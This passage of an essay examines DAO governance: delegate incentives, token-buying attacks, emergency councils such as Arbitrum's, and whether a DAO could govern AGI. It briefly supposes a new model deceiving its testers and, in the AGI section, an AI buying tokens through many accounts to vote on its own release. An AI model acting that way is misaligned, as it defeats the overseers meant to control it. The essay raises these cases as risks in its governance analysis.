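Delegates are supposed to read proposals on behalf of people who don't. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) concludes that delegation often makes inequality worse. Paying delegates to study proposals might help, but the payments are hard to design. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who care only about their pay and the effort of becoming informed. If everyone starts out thinking one answer more likely, no payment rule can make honest voting the best choice at every level of effort. Sharing the money in proportion to votes gives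 delegates no incentive to vote either honestly or dishonestly. Paying only those on the winning side, and only if that side is large enough, works better. However, a delegate who expects the others to approve everything then does best to approve everything too.

Councils and other trusted parties have the best record of stopping attacks. Pahari and colleagues reviewed 28 known incidents and found ten in which somebody had acquired tokens to force a proposal through. Five of the ten failed, each time because a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. But in one of the five successful attacks, somebody had the power to cancel the proposal and didn't use it.

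The clearest recent case is Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. In April 2026 a thief took $292 million from another project, Kelp DAO, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. The network's Security Council temporarily changed the software to freeze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). It acted with help from law enforcement, as The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports. The council could use the same power to freeze anyone's money, so members have to trust it not to, just as they would trust a bank.

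The repairs mostly bring back the institutions that DAOs were meant to replace, but members can limit a council's powers in code and watch it use them. After the 2024 dispute, Compound's members let a group of keyholders cancel malicious proposals for a fixed term. That power expired on 11 September 2025, and nobody proposed renewing it until three days later, according to Tally's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025). A sunset clause for an AGI board could leave a similar gap.

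### AI as clerk, judge or voter

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider, who studies online communities, describes changing his mind about rules that run exactly as written. He used to favour "modular politics", in which a community would assemble its government from ready-made parts, such as a referendum or a panel chosen by lot, using software whose rules nobody could bend. This was meant to stop power from drifting to whoever runs the server. Few communities adopted it, and in DAOs built this way people kept finding ways to follow the rules while defeating their purpose.

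Schneider now reluctantly suggests giving each community an AI agent and a constitution in ordinary language. The agent would run votes and carry out decisions, relying on the constitution's values when its rules didn't cover a case. A large enough majority could overrule the agent. The proposal was partly inspired by the essay Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models.

An agent like this might have refused to empty Beanstalk's treasury, because the payment plainly defeated the purpose of the rules. But someone might also persuade it to break the rules. The company that trains the model would also have some influence over every community that used it, which would be a serious flaw if one of those communities was meant to restrain the company.

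Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also began by looking for a provably optimal way to govern. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (Buterin, 2024), he recalls concluding after five years that this was mathematically impossible. One of his examples is quadratic funding, a method he helped to invent for paying for things that benefit everyone. It is ideal if people act independently, but two people who collude can extract unlimited money. He now favours combining several models and designing rules that take account of the connections between people.

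In a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, Buterin proposed that AI systems do most of the work while people set the direction. For example, a fund might have to divide money among thousands of software projects. A human jury carefully compares a few pairs of projects, competing AI models each propose a division for all of them, and the fund follows the models whose proposals best match the jury's comparisons. This saves a lot of labour but works only where a jury can recognise a good answer. Jurors may be unable to tell, for instance, whether a new model is deceiving its testers.

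Buterin's later statements are more critical of existing DAOs. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he called voting by token holders inefficient and easy to capture, and asked for designs with more privacy and fewer tiring decisions. A month later he suggested that each member have a personal AI agent that learns the member's views and votes accordingly. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* objects that people should vote themselves, in secret. BeTrueCore is promoting a rival product, but its objection is reasonable. Personal agents could raise turnout from 5% to nearly 100%, but if most of them ran on the same company's model, one update to it could change the result of a vote.

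### Could a DAO govern AGI?

A DAO has some advantages for governing powerful technologies. People in any country could join without their government's permission, and everyone could see how each account voted, whereas OpenAI's safety committee keeps its proceedings confidential. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) already proposes DAOs for AI systems that act in the physical world.

A serious problem with token voting is that buying a majority of the votes cast can cost far less than the decision is worth to the buyer. Suppose the tokens of an AGI DAO are worth $100 billion in total, and its rules copy Uniswap's 4% quorum. A company that wants to release a model worth $50 billion could buy 5% of the tokens for about $5 billion, vote with them in the last half hour and sell them afterwards. Even if the tokens lost half their value before the sale, the release would have cost the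 company only $2.5 billion. A quorum of 50% would make this far more expensive, but at the usual turnout the DAO could then never approve anything. That might suit people who want releases to stop, but if halting a release also required a vote, the DAO would be unable to halt one.

Giving each person one vote would lower the influence of money, but false identities would defeat this rule, as they defeat quadratic voting. One person can run thousands of software agents, each with its own account. An account doesn't show whether its owner is human, so the AI that the DAO was supposed to control could buy tokens and vote on its own release.

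Even an honest vote would control only what is on the blockchain. The software can withhold a payment from a company that goes on training a forbidden model, but it can't switch off the company's data centre. Bostrom suggests chips that run only while they receive a coded signal, and the DAO's votes could decide whether to send it. But the chips' owner would have a strong reason to bypass this restriction, and the local government could send police to seize the chips. The DAO would need inspectors and a court to prevent this.

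In 2016, Ethereum developers rescued the ether stolen from The DAO by changing the ledger, which worked because ether exists only as ledger entries. They could not recover copied model weights this way, because the copies would be on ordinary hard drives.

A DAO looks much better as a place to learn. Historians have fewer than 800 constitutions to study from more than two centuries, while Balietti and colleagues had 127,281 DAO proposals from about three years. DAOs also attract real attackers. The group behind the Compound vote gathered tokens worth roughly $33 million, more than any laboratory would pay volunteers to act as attackers in an experiment.

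DAOs could easily run more experiments like the futarchy trials. A DAO could hide the author's vote in half its ballots, chosen at random, and learn within months whether members really follow the author. It could also test a rule that extends voting by two days when a quorum arrives late. A few DAOs already have this rule, and it would probably have given Compound's opponents time to respond. However, the industry that supports DAOs is fragile. Tally, a company that ran votes for hundreds of organisations, announced in 2026 that it was closing because its business was no longer viable.

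People drafting an AGI charter could use a DAO to test its rules on voting, absence and amendment. They could put $5 million in a treasury governed by those rules and let anyone who captured it keep the money. Finding a loophole this way would be worth the loss. If nobody captured the treasury in a year, the drafters would have some evidence that the rules were sound, but not that a company would obey them or that they would withstand someone who stood to gain $50 billion.
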